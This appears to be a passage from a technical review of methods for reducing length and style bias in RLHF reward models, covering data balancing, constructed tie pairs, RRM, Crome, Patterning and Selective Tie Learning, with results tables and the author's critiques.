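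Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that anyone should want such a dataset. A reader in 2022 who was asked to name the president of the United States, with no year given, would answer Joe Biden. That answer is wrong in some contexts, such as a text about 2019, but it is the best default. Balancing a dataset until it has no defaults would make a model worse at the many questions that don't specify a context. They accept, however, that developers may want no default for social stereotypes.

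The argument is sound, but it concerns the removal of *all* spurious correlations. Schwartz and Stanovsky grant that balancing removes some of them and can improve generalisation. A developer who wants a reward model to stop favouring bold type doesn't need a dataset free of every shortcut. But the argument does show that passing a list of balance checks doesn't make a dataset clean, since a large model can use combinations of features that nobody thought to check.

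Schwartz and Stanovsky built on a premise from earlier work that every simple correlation is suspect, which other researchers dispute. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), written at the same time as their paper, separates two ideas that the word "spurious" combines. One is that a feature by itself should carry no information about the label. The other is that changing the feature should not change the label. Only the second concerns causes, and it can't be determined from a dataset's statistics alone, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which features to balance.

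Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a distinction that is easier to apply. Some features, like punctuation in a film review, are irrelevant to the label, and a good model should ignore them. Others, like the word "not", affect the label in a way that depends on context, and even a perfect model has to use them. Balancing suits irrelevant features, such as an invented date inserted into an answer. Length mostly falls in the second group because its value depends on the prompt.

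### When users want a longer answer

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of balancing length. They trained reward models on WebGPT from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model, with and without the balancing procedure of Singhal and colleagues. They also tested their own method, ALBM, which gives the reward model separate outputs for quality and length, plus a third that uses the prompt to set how much length should count. ALBM doesn't alter the data, but it is a useful comparison because it can treat prompts differently.

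| | No repair | Length balancing | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 62.23 | 59.06 | 63.18 |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| Errors where the shorter response won (%) | 64.2 | 37.2 | 46.6 |
| Errors where the longer response won (%) | 19.5 | 44.3 | 30.5 |
| Mean length of the trained policy's answers (tokens) | 261 | 125 | 228 |

Balancing lowered accuracy by 3.2 points and pushed the correlation with length slightly below zero. The effect on the policy was much larger. Its answers averaged 198 tokens before reinforcement learning. Training against the unrepaired reward model lengthened them to 261, and training against the balanced one shortened them to 125. The two-channel formula predicts this kind of reversal, but Bu and colleagues did not measure the quantities in the formula, and other causes are possible.

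They interpret the accuracy loss as damage to prompts on which users want length. Their example is a request to "explain like I'm five", which they contrast with a narrow question about what makes garlic spicy. The error rates in the table are weaker support for this than they look. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" if the longer response won and "length-neutral" if the shorter one did, so the categories come from the label and not from anything in the prompt. Any model that stops favouring long responses will make more errors where the long response won, whatever the user wanted. (The two error rates also don't average to the overall accuracies under any single division of the test set, so they are only approximate.)

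The test labels come from the same annotators as the training labels. If those annotators sometimes chose a worse answer because it was longer, a reward model without this bias will be scored as wrong on those pairs, which lowers its accuracy. Part of the 3.2-point drop may therefore come from removing length bias as intended.

Comparing the policies directly avoids relying on the annotators' labels. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy trained on the balanced reward model won 25 percent of its comparisons with the unrepaired policy, tied 30 percent and lost 45 percent. The ALBM policy won 37 percent and lost 28 percent, with answers nearly twice as long as the balanced policy's. GPT-4o may itself favour longer answers, which would count against the balanced policy. But even on the prompts where annotators had chosen the shorter response, the balanced policy won only 30 percent and lost 34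 percent, so halving the length of its answers brought no clear gain on those prompts either.

Bu and colleagues have better evidence that the value of length varies by prompt. In a sample of forum posts on academia, cooking, baking and law, they found that the correlation between human ratings and length differed by subject. Their uncorrected reward model relied heavily on length in every subject, while ALBM's reliance on length followed the human pattern more closely. The posts were grouped by topic, so this evidence is not circular in the way the error rates are.

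How much accuracy balancing loses also depends on the data and the model. On a set of dialogues the reward models had not trained on, accuracy barely changed, from 63.4 to 63.3 percent, while on StackExchange questions it fell from 60.7 to 54.2 percent. With other base models trained on WebGPT, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for Llama 3 8B and 5.7 for Vicuna 13B. ALBM, which adapts to the prompt, was more accurate than balancing in all four tests but more accurate than the unrepaired model only on the dialogues.

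A fixed rule can preserve some of the useful signal. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* notes among its limitations that users sometimes ask explicitly for longer and more detailed answers. A developer could search for such requests and exclude those pairs from balancing. The rule would still miss, for example, a question about a tenancy dispute that never mentions length but needs four paragraphs to answer safely.

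## Adding constructed pairs that cancel a feature

Deleting pairs shrinks the dataset, and balancing length can make a model prefer short answers. A developer can instead keep every original pair and add new ones in which the spurious feature varies without predicting the label. The simplest addition is a tie, a pair of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features.

### Training on ties

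Suppose two answers both name the capital of Australia correctly, one in a single word and the other in a paragraph. Moya and colleagues add such pairs to the training data and flip a coin to decide which response to label as chosen. Averaged over the two outcomes, the loss on each pair is the softer relabelling loss from earlier with p = 0.5, which is lowest when the margin is zero. The two responses differ only in length, so the model reaches a zero margin by giving length no weight. The coin flip is essential because if the longer response always lost, the pairs would teach the model to penalize length.

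In the formula w = 2Σ⁻¹μ, the coin flips make the average difference across ties zero, so ties add nothing to μ. They add only to Σ_ss, the squared length difference per original pair. In the earlier example, μ was (0.5, 0.2) and Σ had 0.3 off the diagonal. Adding enough ties to raise Σ_ss from 1 to 2 gives

$$w_s = \frac{2\,(0.2 - 0.3 \times 0.5)}{1 \times 2 - 0.3^2} = \frac{0.10}{1.91} \approx 0.05$$

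The weight on length falls from 0.11 to 0.05, while the weight on accuracy barely moves, from 0.97 to 0.98.

Ties increase the denominator but don't change the numerator, so with one spurious feature they shrink its weight towards zero without changing its sign. Balancing, by contrast, pushed the weight past zero to −0.33. Adding the same ties to the balanced data would roughly halve that error, to −0.16. A developer who uses ties doesn't need to know how much of the length gap comes from judges rewarding accuracy.

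The number of ties required depends on how much the two responses in each tie differ in length. If they differ as much as the responses in ordinary pairs do, doubling Σ_ss takes one tie per original pair. If they differ twice as much, the squared difference is four times as large, so one tie per four original pairs is enough.

Moya and colleagues tested this on the two tasks from their study of leakage. In the small neural network, accuracy under a reversed correlation had stayed near 25 percent however much ordinary data they added. When they made a quarter of the pairs ties, accuracy rose to about 70 percent. For the hotel task, they took pairs of hotels of nearly equal value and randomly gave one the most impressive spurious attributes and the other the least impressive. The table shows the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after DPO, in percent.

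| Spurious correlation at test time | No ties | 30 percent ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| Absent | 74.0 | 82.9 |
| Reversed | 64.2 | 86.7 |

Some reliance on the spurious attributes remains, because a model that ignored them would score about the same in all three rows. In a separate series of runs, a small share of ties produced much of the improvement. Accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from 64.1 to 75.5 percent when ties made up a tenth of the data, and to 86.4 percent when they made up half.

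Moya and colleagues set the true value of every hotel in these experiments, so they knew which ones were equally good. With real preference data, someone has to establish that two answers are equally good, and Moya and colleagues describe constructing ties automatically as an open problem. Developers who know the spurious feature can edit it directly, those who only suspect several features can rewrite answers to vary each one, and those with no list can take responses from other prompts.

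### Borrowing responses from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) constructs pairs using responses from other prompts. It starts from a causal graph with two possible routes to the label. One runs through a contextual signal, which is how well each response answers the prompt. The other runs through an artifact, which is anything a reader could notice without seeing the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. The reward model should learn only the contextual route. In ordinary data, however, both responses answer the prompt, so a model can predict many labels from artifacts without using the prompt. If the signal and the artifact are perfectly correlated, the data can't show whether the artifact affects the label.

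RRM separates the two by shuffling responses across prompts. It combines each prompt's own chosen and rejected responses with those from two other randomly drawn examples, which gives six responses and 15 possible pairs.

| Pair | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own two responses | 1 | Original label |
| One own response, one borrowed | 8 | Own response wins |
| Two borrowed responses | 6 | Tie |

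Suppose one example asks for a soup recipe and another asks about income tax. The recipe uses bold headings and the tax answer is plain. The recipe wins under the soup prompt and loses under the tax prompt, so bold type doesn't predict the winner. Across the full set of mixed pairs, every response wins four times and loses four times. Winners and losers therefore have the same average value for any feature that depends only on the response, including features nobody thought to list. Balancing by a fixed rule equalizes only the features in the rule.

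Most of the 14 new pairs per prompt are too easy to teach a model much. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model on the original data and ran it on a random half of the new pairs. They kept a pair only if the predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. A tied pair passes this filter if the model gives one of its two irrelevant responses a probability of at least 0.7, which suggests that the model is relying on an artifact. The dataset grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, so about a third of the tested pairs passed.

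After filtering, the data is no longer exactly balanced. Chosen responses in the final data are shorter on average than rejected ones, probably because the borrowed responses that misled the ordinary model tended to be long. The filter also makes the full recipe a one-time model-based method, although a fixed rule creates the pairs and labels.

Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on both datasets, as a model that reads two responses together and predicts which is better. Its RewardBench accuracies, in percent, were:

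| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 |
| RRM | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 |

Chat Hard improved by 14 points, but Reasoning fell by 4. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in maths and code. That would explain why Reasoning didn't improve, but not why it fell. Another possible cause is that the new pairs mostly teach relevance, which doesn't distinguish a right solution to an equation from a wrong one. The new pairs also outnumber the originals by more than two to one.

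They also used each reward model to label responses for DPO. The policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 33.5 to 52.5 percent, while its uncorrected win rate rose only from 41.1 to 43.3 percent. Its answers shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Leaving out the ties lowered the corrected rate by only 0.8 points and slightly raised the score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, so the mixed pairs produced nearly all of the gain. Much of the gain may come from correcting the length bias alone, since ODIN, a reward model with separate outputs for quality and length, reached 48.3 percent without addressing any other artifact.

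The labelling rule assumes that a rejected response is still an acceptable answer to its own prompt, which can be false for dangerous requests. If a user asks how to pick a neighbour's lock and the rejected response explains how, RRM labels that response as better than a soup recipe taken from another prompt.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) later compared RRM with ordinary training on UltraFeedback, using three base models, each trained both as a pairwise model and with the Bradley–Terry loss. RRM had the higher RewardBench average in all six comparisons, by 1.3 to 12.5 points. The improvement on Chat Hard also appeared in all six, at 7.4 to 13.4 points, so that improvement does not depend on the original dataset or base model. The drop on Reasoning appeared in only one. Safety improved in four, stayed level in one and fell by 2.8 points in the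 other.

### Editing length and content separately

Borrowed responses differ from the prompt's own in almost every respect, so they give little information about small differences in quality. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) constructs closer comparisons by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite existing responses. Some rewrites keep the content but change the length, for example by adding filler or cutting repetition. Others remove a detail or substitute a wrong one, or change the content in some other way, while staying the same length. Responses count as equally long if their lengths fall in the same one of five bins.

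Kim and colleagues sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was the longer one and generated about 945,000 rewrites. They then discarded the original labels and scored the pairs with a reference reward model. If the model scored a long response A above a shorter response B, but scored B higher after A was rewritten to B's length, they counted a flip. They classified a pair as length-biased if more than half of its comparisons flipped, which was true of 47 percent of pairs.

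Each flip produces a training pair in which B beats the rewritten A. The method also adds pairs in which an original response beats a degraded version of similar length. The resulting 412,286 constructed pairs made up the fine-tuning data, so the method is closer to replacing the dataset than to adding to it. It is also a one-time model-based method, because the reference model determines which pairs are included. That model's other biases can therefore affect the data. For example, if it favours bold type, a flip may select B for its formatting.

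Both kinds of training pair hold length nearly constant. In the two-channel formula, a pair with no length difference adds nothing to μ_s, Σ_cs or Σ_ss. A new model trained on such pairs therefore has no length signal to learn from, but a model that already favours long responses gets no direct correction. Training on a tie between the long and short versions of A would correct it, but the method never does this.

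The results fit this analysis but don't prove it. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned an existing length-biased reward model in two ways and tested each version on pairs in which human judges had preferred the shorter response. Updating all the parameters raised accuracy from 24.9 to 49.3 percent. Using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, left it at 24.8 percent. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the limits of partial fine-tuning, which is another possible explanation.

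A score of 49.3 percent is no better than guessing. On RewardBench, the fully fine-tuned model was also close to chance, scoring 49.1 to 52.9 percent in all four categories. The original model had scored 71.8 percent on Chat and 33.4 percent on Safety. Fine-tuning apparently removed the preference for length without teaching the model much about quality. On the five RewardBench 2 domains other than Ties, Kim and colleagues report an average of 25.0 percent for the original model and 27.6 percent for the repaired one. But the original model's five listed scores average 29.3 percent, which would put it ahead of the repaired model.

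The policies improved far more than these scores suggest. In comparisons with Llama 2 7B Chat, the length-corrected win rate rose from 19.0 percent with the original reward model to 37.2 percent with the repaired one. The uncorrected rate rose from 28.5 to 32.6 percent, and the average answer length fell from 2,048 to 1,118. Shorter answers alone can't explain the improvement, because a policy trained with ODIN wrote even shorter ones and won only 11.3 percent of its uncorrected comparisons. The repaired reward model may have been better at ranking the policy's own responses than those in the benchmark, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

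### Pairs that differ in a core feature

A model can satisfy every tie by giving all responses the same score. The original pairs counteract this, and ties that match exactly in accuracy don't reduce the weight on accuracy. But real ties rarely match exactly. In the running example, if small random differences in accuracy between tied responses raise Σ_cc from 1 to 1.1, the weight on accuracy falls from 0.98 to 0.89. Adding pairs that differ only in accuracy, with the more accurate response always preferred, raises μ_c and restores that weight.

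Srivastava and colleagues add both kinds of pair in a method called Crome, which has four steps:

1. A language model lists the core features that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of those features, and the better version becomes the chosen response.
3. The method attaches an unrelated question to pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, and labels them as ties.
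4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and the method keeps those on which this model is wrong or unsure.

The unrelated questions counter a side effect of the rewriting. Making an explanation of photosynthesis clearer may also make it longer, so training on the new pair rewards length along with clarity. Neither version answers a question about train times, so labeling them a tie under that question trains the model not to reward the extra length by itself. This works without developers having to name length as a spurious feature.

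Srivastava and colleagues also prove, for an idealized model, that the error in the learned weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that changing a core feature leaves the spurious ones unchanged, which is not true of the photosynthesis example.

In the six comparisons on RewardBench, Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points above RRM's. Most of the advantage came from Safety, where Crome led by 6.5 to 12.4 points. Crome was behind RRM in three of the six comparisons on Chat Hard, the category where RRM had improved most consistently, so it is not clearly better there. Crome did better on reWordBench, which changes RewardBench items by paraphrasing them or inserting irrelevant text. The pairwise Gemma 2 9B version beat the baselines on 21 of 23 types of change. When each reward model picked the best of 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's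 pick in 45 percent of cases and RRM's in 22 percent, with the rest tied.

Part of the gain may come from the model that wrote the new pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash is stronger than the models being trained, and its corrections may teach them facts and safety norms that they couldn't learn from RRM's shuffled responses. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment using Gemma 3 27B to write the pairs and still beat RRM by 2.6 points on average. This suggests the gain doesn't depend entirely on Gemini, but Gemma 3 27B is also larger and newer than the 9-billion-parameter model trained on its pairs.

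Crome did worse on both benchmarks with core-feature pairs alone than with any type of tie added, whereas ties contributed almost nothing in RRM. This is probably because RRM's mixed pairs already balance spurious features between winners and losers, while rewriting an answer to improve it can introduce a new imbalance.

### When a rewrite changes the content

Apart from RRM, which rewrites nothing, these methods rely on each edit changing only the intended feature. Kim and colleagues explicitly assume that a response can be split approximately into content and length, and that a rewrite can change either while preserving the other. For a tie, the assumption is that the rewrite changes only the spurious feature.

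Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is suitable for back pain. A long answer says yes, gives the usual dose, and warns people who take blood thinners to ask a doctor first. If a language model shortens this answer and drops the warning, an automatic check may still accept the two versions as equivalent because most of the advice is the same, even though the shorter one could lead someone to harm.

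Labelling them as a tie teaches the model that the warning has no value. It also distorts the weight on length. Suppose that in every tie of the running example, the longer response's lead in accuracy (which here includes completeness) is 0.3 times its lead in length. The ties that add 1 to Σ_ss now also add 0.3 to Σ_cs and 0.09 to Σ_cc, and the weight on length becomes −0.09 instead of 0.05. The model still rewards accuracy, so it can bring the margin towards zero only by penalizing length. More ties of this kind would increase the error, pushing the weight towards −0.29.

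The same rewrite could produce a false diagnosis in Kim and colleagues' method. If the reference model preferred the long answer because of its warning, removing the warning may make the model switch to the other response, which the method would count as length bias. The new label could still be correct, because the other response may be better than the version without the warning. But the fine-tuning data lacks the original comparison, which the long answer won because of its warning.

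Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check whether each rewrite had preserved the content, and it rejected fewer than 1 percent of those meant to do so. Either GPT-4o-mini was very reliable or the check was lenient. A general similarity measure is poorly suited here because one missing sentence can matter more than all the unchanged ones. Lost content may be one reason training on counterfactuals hurt performance in DynaCF's experiments.

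Crome's ties avoid the problem, since neither version of the ibuprofen answer helps someone asking about trains. But their effect may not transfer fully, because a large model could learn to ignore length only when both answers are irrelevant. The reWordBench results suggest that some of the robustness does transfer to relevant answers. On that benchmark, though, Srivastava and colleagues got their best results from a different kind of tie, made by rewriting the rejected response to match the chosen one's content. Imperfect rewrites can therefore still be useful. For the ibuprofen answer, a developer could add a pair in which one version has only the warning replaced, with harmless text of the same length, and label the version with the warning as better.

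## Scoring pairs once with a trained model

RRM and Crome filter their new pairs with an ordinary reward model. This filtering shows where the model makes errors, but not which training pairs caused them. Two recent one-time methods measure how individual pairs affect a bias, then use the results to reweight the data or choose what to add.

### From a biased model to a weight for every pair

Patterning, the method of Wang and colleagues, estimates every pair's effect on a reward model from a single trained model. Measuring these effects directly would require retraining the model once for each pair, with that pair left out. Wang and colleagues applied Patterning to the Gemma 2 9B reward model whose RM-Bench scores appear earlier, using 74,508 pairs from its training set, Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2.

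They first generated 400 slightly different copies of the model using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampling algorithm that adds random noise to training steps while a penalty keeps the parameters close to their starting point. The copies all fit the training data well, but some rely more on length than others.

They then measured the copies' losses on the training pairs and on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench. Suppose a long answer won in one training pair, and the copies with a low loss on that pair also tend to have a low loss on Easy and a high loss on Hard. More weight on the pair would favour models like these copies, so it would lower the Easy loss and raise the Hard loss. The susceptibility of split i to pair j expresses this as a covariance across the copies:

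$$\chi_{ij} = -\mathrm{Cov}\left(\phi_i,\ \ell_j - L\right)$$

φᵢ is the loss on the split, ℓⱼ is the loss on the pair, and L is the average training loss. A positive value means that more weight on the pair raises the loss on the split.

The susceptibilities form a matrix χ with one row per split and one column per pair. The developer chooses a target dμ, which lists the desired change in each split's loss, and solves for weight changes that would produce it. Many solutions exist because there are far more pairs than splits. The pseudo-inverse of χ gives the one with the smallest sum of squares:

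$$s = \chi^\top(\chi\chi^\top)^{-1}d\mu \qquad w_j = 1 + \alpha s_j$$

The constant α sets the strength of the repair. A hypothetical example has four pairs, α = 1, and a target that raises the Easy loss by 1 and lowers the Hard loss by 1.

| Pair | Susceptibility of Easy | Susceptibility of Hard | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short right answer beats long wrong one | +1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Long right answer beats short wrong one | −1 | +1 | 0.5 |
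| Right answer beats wrong one of equal length | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer beats right one of equal length | +1 | +1 | 1 |

The weights change only for pairs that affect the preference for length. The mislabelled pair in the last row keeps its weight of 1, while the pair with the short correct answer gains weight.

Wang and colleagues chose the target (2, −1, −2) for Easy, Normal and Hard. This target raises the loss on Easy because a model that relies less on style loses an advantage there. They set α to 250 after comparing several targets and strengths.

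The formula gave 5.3 percent of the pairs a negative weight. They swapped the two labels in these pairs and used the weight's absolute value, which only approximates a negative weight. Swapping multiplies the size of the gradient by e^m, so a pair with a margin of 2 has about seven times the intended effect. They then trained a new reward model from the original Gemma 2 9B on the reweighted data.

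### What the new weights changed

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs. The weaker version uses the target (4, −1, −2) with α = 100. The fifteen-target version sets a separate target for each split in each of five domains.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
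| Three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Three targets, weaker | 80.8 | 69.8 | 51.5 | 67.4 | 77.2 |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points (standard error 1.2) and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, shrinking the gap between them from 45 points to 17. Overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points before rounding, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4. Accuracy also fell slightly on Normal, where style favours neither answer, so the model relied less on style but became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. RM-Bench supplied both the targets and the main test, which makes the gain on Hard easier to achieve than a gain on an unrelated benchmark.

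The average conceals large differences between domains. Each cell below gives Easy accuracy, then Hard accuracy.

| Domain | Original weights | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 / 29.9 | 65.5 / 65.9 | 88.5 / 42.0 |
| Code | 73.0 / 29.1 | 73.2 / 29.4 | 70.9 / 31.2 |
| Maths | 88.7 / 21.4 | 77.3 / 35.2 | 71.5 / 44.1 |
| Harmful requests | 99.1 / 96.9 | 92.8 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 97.7 |
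| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 96.3 / 74.9 | 52.2 / 89.1 | 94.6 / 84.7 |

With three targets, the gap disappeared in chat, stayed at 44 points in code and reversed on harmless requests that sound dangerous. A target for the average over all domains does not determine which domains the change will come from.

Patterning appears to do more than reduce the weight of pairs in which the longer response won, which would take less compute. Its weights correlate with the length difference at only −0.23. Wang and colleagues also tested weights based on length alone. In a single run, these raised Hard accuracy to 72.0 percent but cut Easy accuracy to 46.3 percent and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points, whereas patterning lowered it by 1.5.

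That test is weak evidence against a length rule because the rule was so extreme. For most pairs, its weights changed with length about 19 times as steeply as the overall trend in patterning's weights, as calculated from the correlation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a milder rule might do as well as patterning, but they did not try one. They also found that among pairs of similar length, the three-target weights had almost no correlation with lists or headings, so this version acted mainly on length.

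### Tracing a side effect to its cause

Patterning gives each pair its own weight, so developers can look for the pairs behind a side effect. The largest side effect was a 44-point drop in Easy accuracy on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. For these requests, the right response answers the question and the wrong one refuses.

Answers are usually much longer than refusals, so Wang and colleagues searched the training data for pairs in which the preferred response was an answer with more than twice as many words as the rejected refusal. They found 2,112. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and had swapped the labels of 27 percent of them, so nearly 600 pairs taught the model to prefer refusing. Almost all of the 2,112 pairs came from the harmless prompts in WildGuard, a safety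 dataset. Judging by other pairs with a similar length gap, length accounts for about 60 percent of the reduction in their weight.

To test the explanation, they reset these pairs to a weight of 1 and trained again. Easy accuracy on the harmless requests rose from 52.2 to 83.0 percent, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. Overall Hard accuracy rose slightly to 57.0 percent, and RewardBench 2 stayed at 76.0. Reweighting these pairs had therefore caused much of the loss without measurably improving Hard accuracy, and a fixed exception written by a person worked better than the calculated weights.

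The fifteen-target version protected the harmless requests without exception and raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. But Hard accuracy rose by only 10.2 points, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3. The weaker three-target version gained almost as much on Hard, 9.2 points, and lost only 0.2 on RewardBench 2, though in one run it cut Easy accuracy on the harmless requests by 25 points.

One likely reason for the fifteen-target version's loss on RewardBench 2 is that it swapped the labels of 18.1 percent of the pairs, more than three times as many as the main three-target version. Another is that it reduced the weight of useful data. In Magpie Ultra, which supplies 30 percent of the pairs, a model trained to follow instructions wrote the chosen responses and a base model without that training wrote the rejected ones. On average, giving these pairs more weight would lower the loss on most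 of the 15 targets, but it would lower the Easy losses more than the Hard ones, so patterning reduced their weight. Wang and colleagues did not test how much either factor contributed.

### Using the same weights on other models

Weights from one model would be more useful if developers could apply them to others. Wang and colleagues trained three other models with the weights calculated for Gemma 2 9B, again with five runs each. The table shows the change in percentage points relative to the same model with the original weights.

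| Model | Hard, three targets | RewardBench 2, three targets | Hard, fifteen targets | RewardBench 2, fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +14.2 | −1.4 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | −3.2 | +8.3 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | −2.2 | +6.7 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | −0.6 | +1.9 | −4.8 |

The three-target weights worked about as well on the smaller and larger Gemma models as on the original. On Llama, the gain was 2.8 points with a standard error of 1.6, so it could be due to chance. Llama's bias was not unusual, with accuracy of 86.2 percent on Easy and 46.6 percent on Hard before the repair. It was also not especially hard to remove, since the inference edit by Sun and colleagues raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points on a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Two models with similar biases on a benchmark can therefore need different weights.

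The fifteen-target weights lowered Llama's RewardBench 2 score as much as they lowered the Gemma models' scores, with little gain on Hard. This would make sense if swapped labels harm any model, while the benefit depends on how the scored model learned its bias.

### Choosing which ties to add

Patterning changes the weights of existing pairs, whereas *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained model to choose which ties to add. Some ties are more useful than others because a tie has no effect if the model already gives its two responses the same score.

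They first train a model on the ordinary pairs. For a given tie, let d be the difference between its two responses in spurious features, and let m be the margin that the model gives them. With DPO's constant β set to 1 and the loss averaged over the coin flip that decides the label, the tie's gradient on the spurious weights is

$$\left(\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) d$$

The factor in brackets is the strength of the tie's push. It is 0 at a margin of 0, about 0.38 at a margin of 2, and never more than 0.5.

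The push also needs the right direction, which the paper calls alignment. Let E be the model's reliance on spurious features, defined as the average square of the part of the margin that comes from them. The influence of tie j is the predicted fall in E from adding it to N ordinary pairs:

$$A_j = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma(m_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\, \nabla E^\top K^{-1} d_j$$

∇E is the direction in which reliance grows fastest. K measures how strongly the ordinary pairs resist a change in each spurious weight once the core weights have readjusted. For small changes, the influence of a set of ties is the sum of their individual influences, so the best set of 500 is the 500 ties with the highest influence.

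A tie can have negative influence. Suppose a model overrates both length and bold type, and a tie pairs a long plain answer with a short bold one. If the model slightly prefers the bold answer, training on the tie lowers the weight on bold type and raises the weight on length. The model's total reliance on the two features then rises if ordinary pairs differ much more in length than in bold type.

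Moya and colleagues checked the formula in a linear model with known features by adding each tie separately and retraining. The predicted changes in reliance had a relative error of 4.2 percent and the right sign for 99.8 percent of ties.

Computing influence for a language model requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of K. Ranking ties by the absolute value of m takes less compute, because it only requires scoring each response. Moya and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected influence of a tie with margin m is proportional to m(σ(m) − ½), so a tie with a margin of 2 has about 12 times the expected influence of one with a margin of 0.5. A large margin means a stronger push, and it also suggests better alignment, because the two responses probably differ in the features the model relies on most.

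The proof assumes that the margin is a weighted sum of features and that training has reached its minimum. It also assumes that the spurious differences among ties follow a normal distribution with the same proportions as in ordinary pairs. The two responses in each tie must also match exactly in their core features.

The last assumption could cause the most trouble in practice. One of the two versions of the ibuprofen answer from earlier lacks the warning about blood thinners. A good model scores the version with the warning higher, so this false tie has a large margin and ranks above many true ones. Random selection does not favour false ties in this way.

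Moya and colleagues avoided this problem by using tasks in which they could construct exact ties. For the hotel task, they replaced seven irrelevant details in a hotel's profile, such as its lobby size, with those of another hotel. For the emoji task, they inserted blue diamonds into pairs of safe and unsafe responses, nearly always more in the safe one. Each tie paired a safe response with the same text without diamonds. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs plus ties from a pool of 2,000, and tested it with the spurious correlation reversed or absent. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three seeds.

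| Ties added | Hotels, reversed | Hotels, absent | Emojis, reversed | Emojis, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6 | 85.7 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.1 | 92.9 | 68.4 | 81.3 |
| All 2,000 | 95.3 | 95.8 | 75.5 | 84.0 |

Choosing ties by margin added 17.5 points on hotels and 9.1 on emojis when the correlation was reversed. A model could also score well on that test by learning the opposite shortcut, such as preferring fewer diamonds. The columns where the correlation is absent make this unlikely, because an opposite shortcut would not help there.

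The full influence calculation did no better than the margin rule. With 500 ties and the correlation absent, it reached 93.1 percent on hotels and 79.5 percent on emojis. The emoji ties differ only in the number of diamonds, so alignment may add little information, and errors in estimating it could make the ranking worse. With the correlation reversed, the margin rule also beat random selection on a larger model, Qwen3-4B, by 62.6 to 27.2 percent on hotels and 71.1 to 63.4 percent on emojis, but these figures come from a single run.

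### Whether one measurement is enough

Patterning weights and tie influences are first-order estimates of the effect of a small change to the data while the rest stays the same. Each actual change alters the model and therefore the scores of all the other pairs. Suppose many ties in a pool differ only in lobby size, and all of them have large margins at first. After the model has trained on 50 of them, training on the rest may correct little, but a fixed ranking still puts them ahead of ties that differ in floor number.

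Wang and colleagues made large changes. They calculated that the loss changes in their targets were about as large as the losses themselves. They could therefore take the direction of the repair from the theory, but had to find its strength by training models with different settings and comparing the results. This is a slow form of feedback from trained models, even though they measured the susceptibilities only once.

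Scoring the pairs once still helped. In the linear model, 100 ties chosen by margin gave the same accuracy as about 300 random ones. In the language-model experiments, the fixed ranking beat random selection at every budget below the full pool. Weights also transferred within the Gemma family, which suggests that scores can remain useful after the model changes.

These results compare one measurement with none, so they don't show whether a second measurement would help. To test this directly, one could choose 250 ties, train a model, rescore the remaining 1,750 and choose 250 more, then compare the result with choosing 500 ties from a single ranking. Neither paper includes such a test. Rescoring would probably help most when the pool contains many similar ties or when the repair changes a large share of the weights.

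Scoring pairs after training also has an advantage over scoring them early. Before DPO training begins, the policy is identical to its reference copy, so every margin is zero and the pairs cannot be ranked. Shortcuts become visible only after the model has learned them, so a method that adjusts weights during training starts with much less information than a finished model provides.

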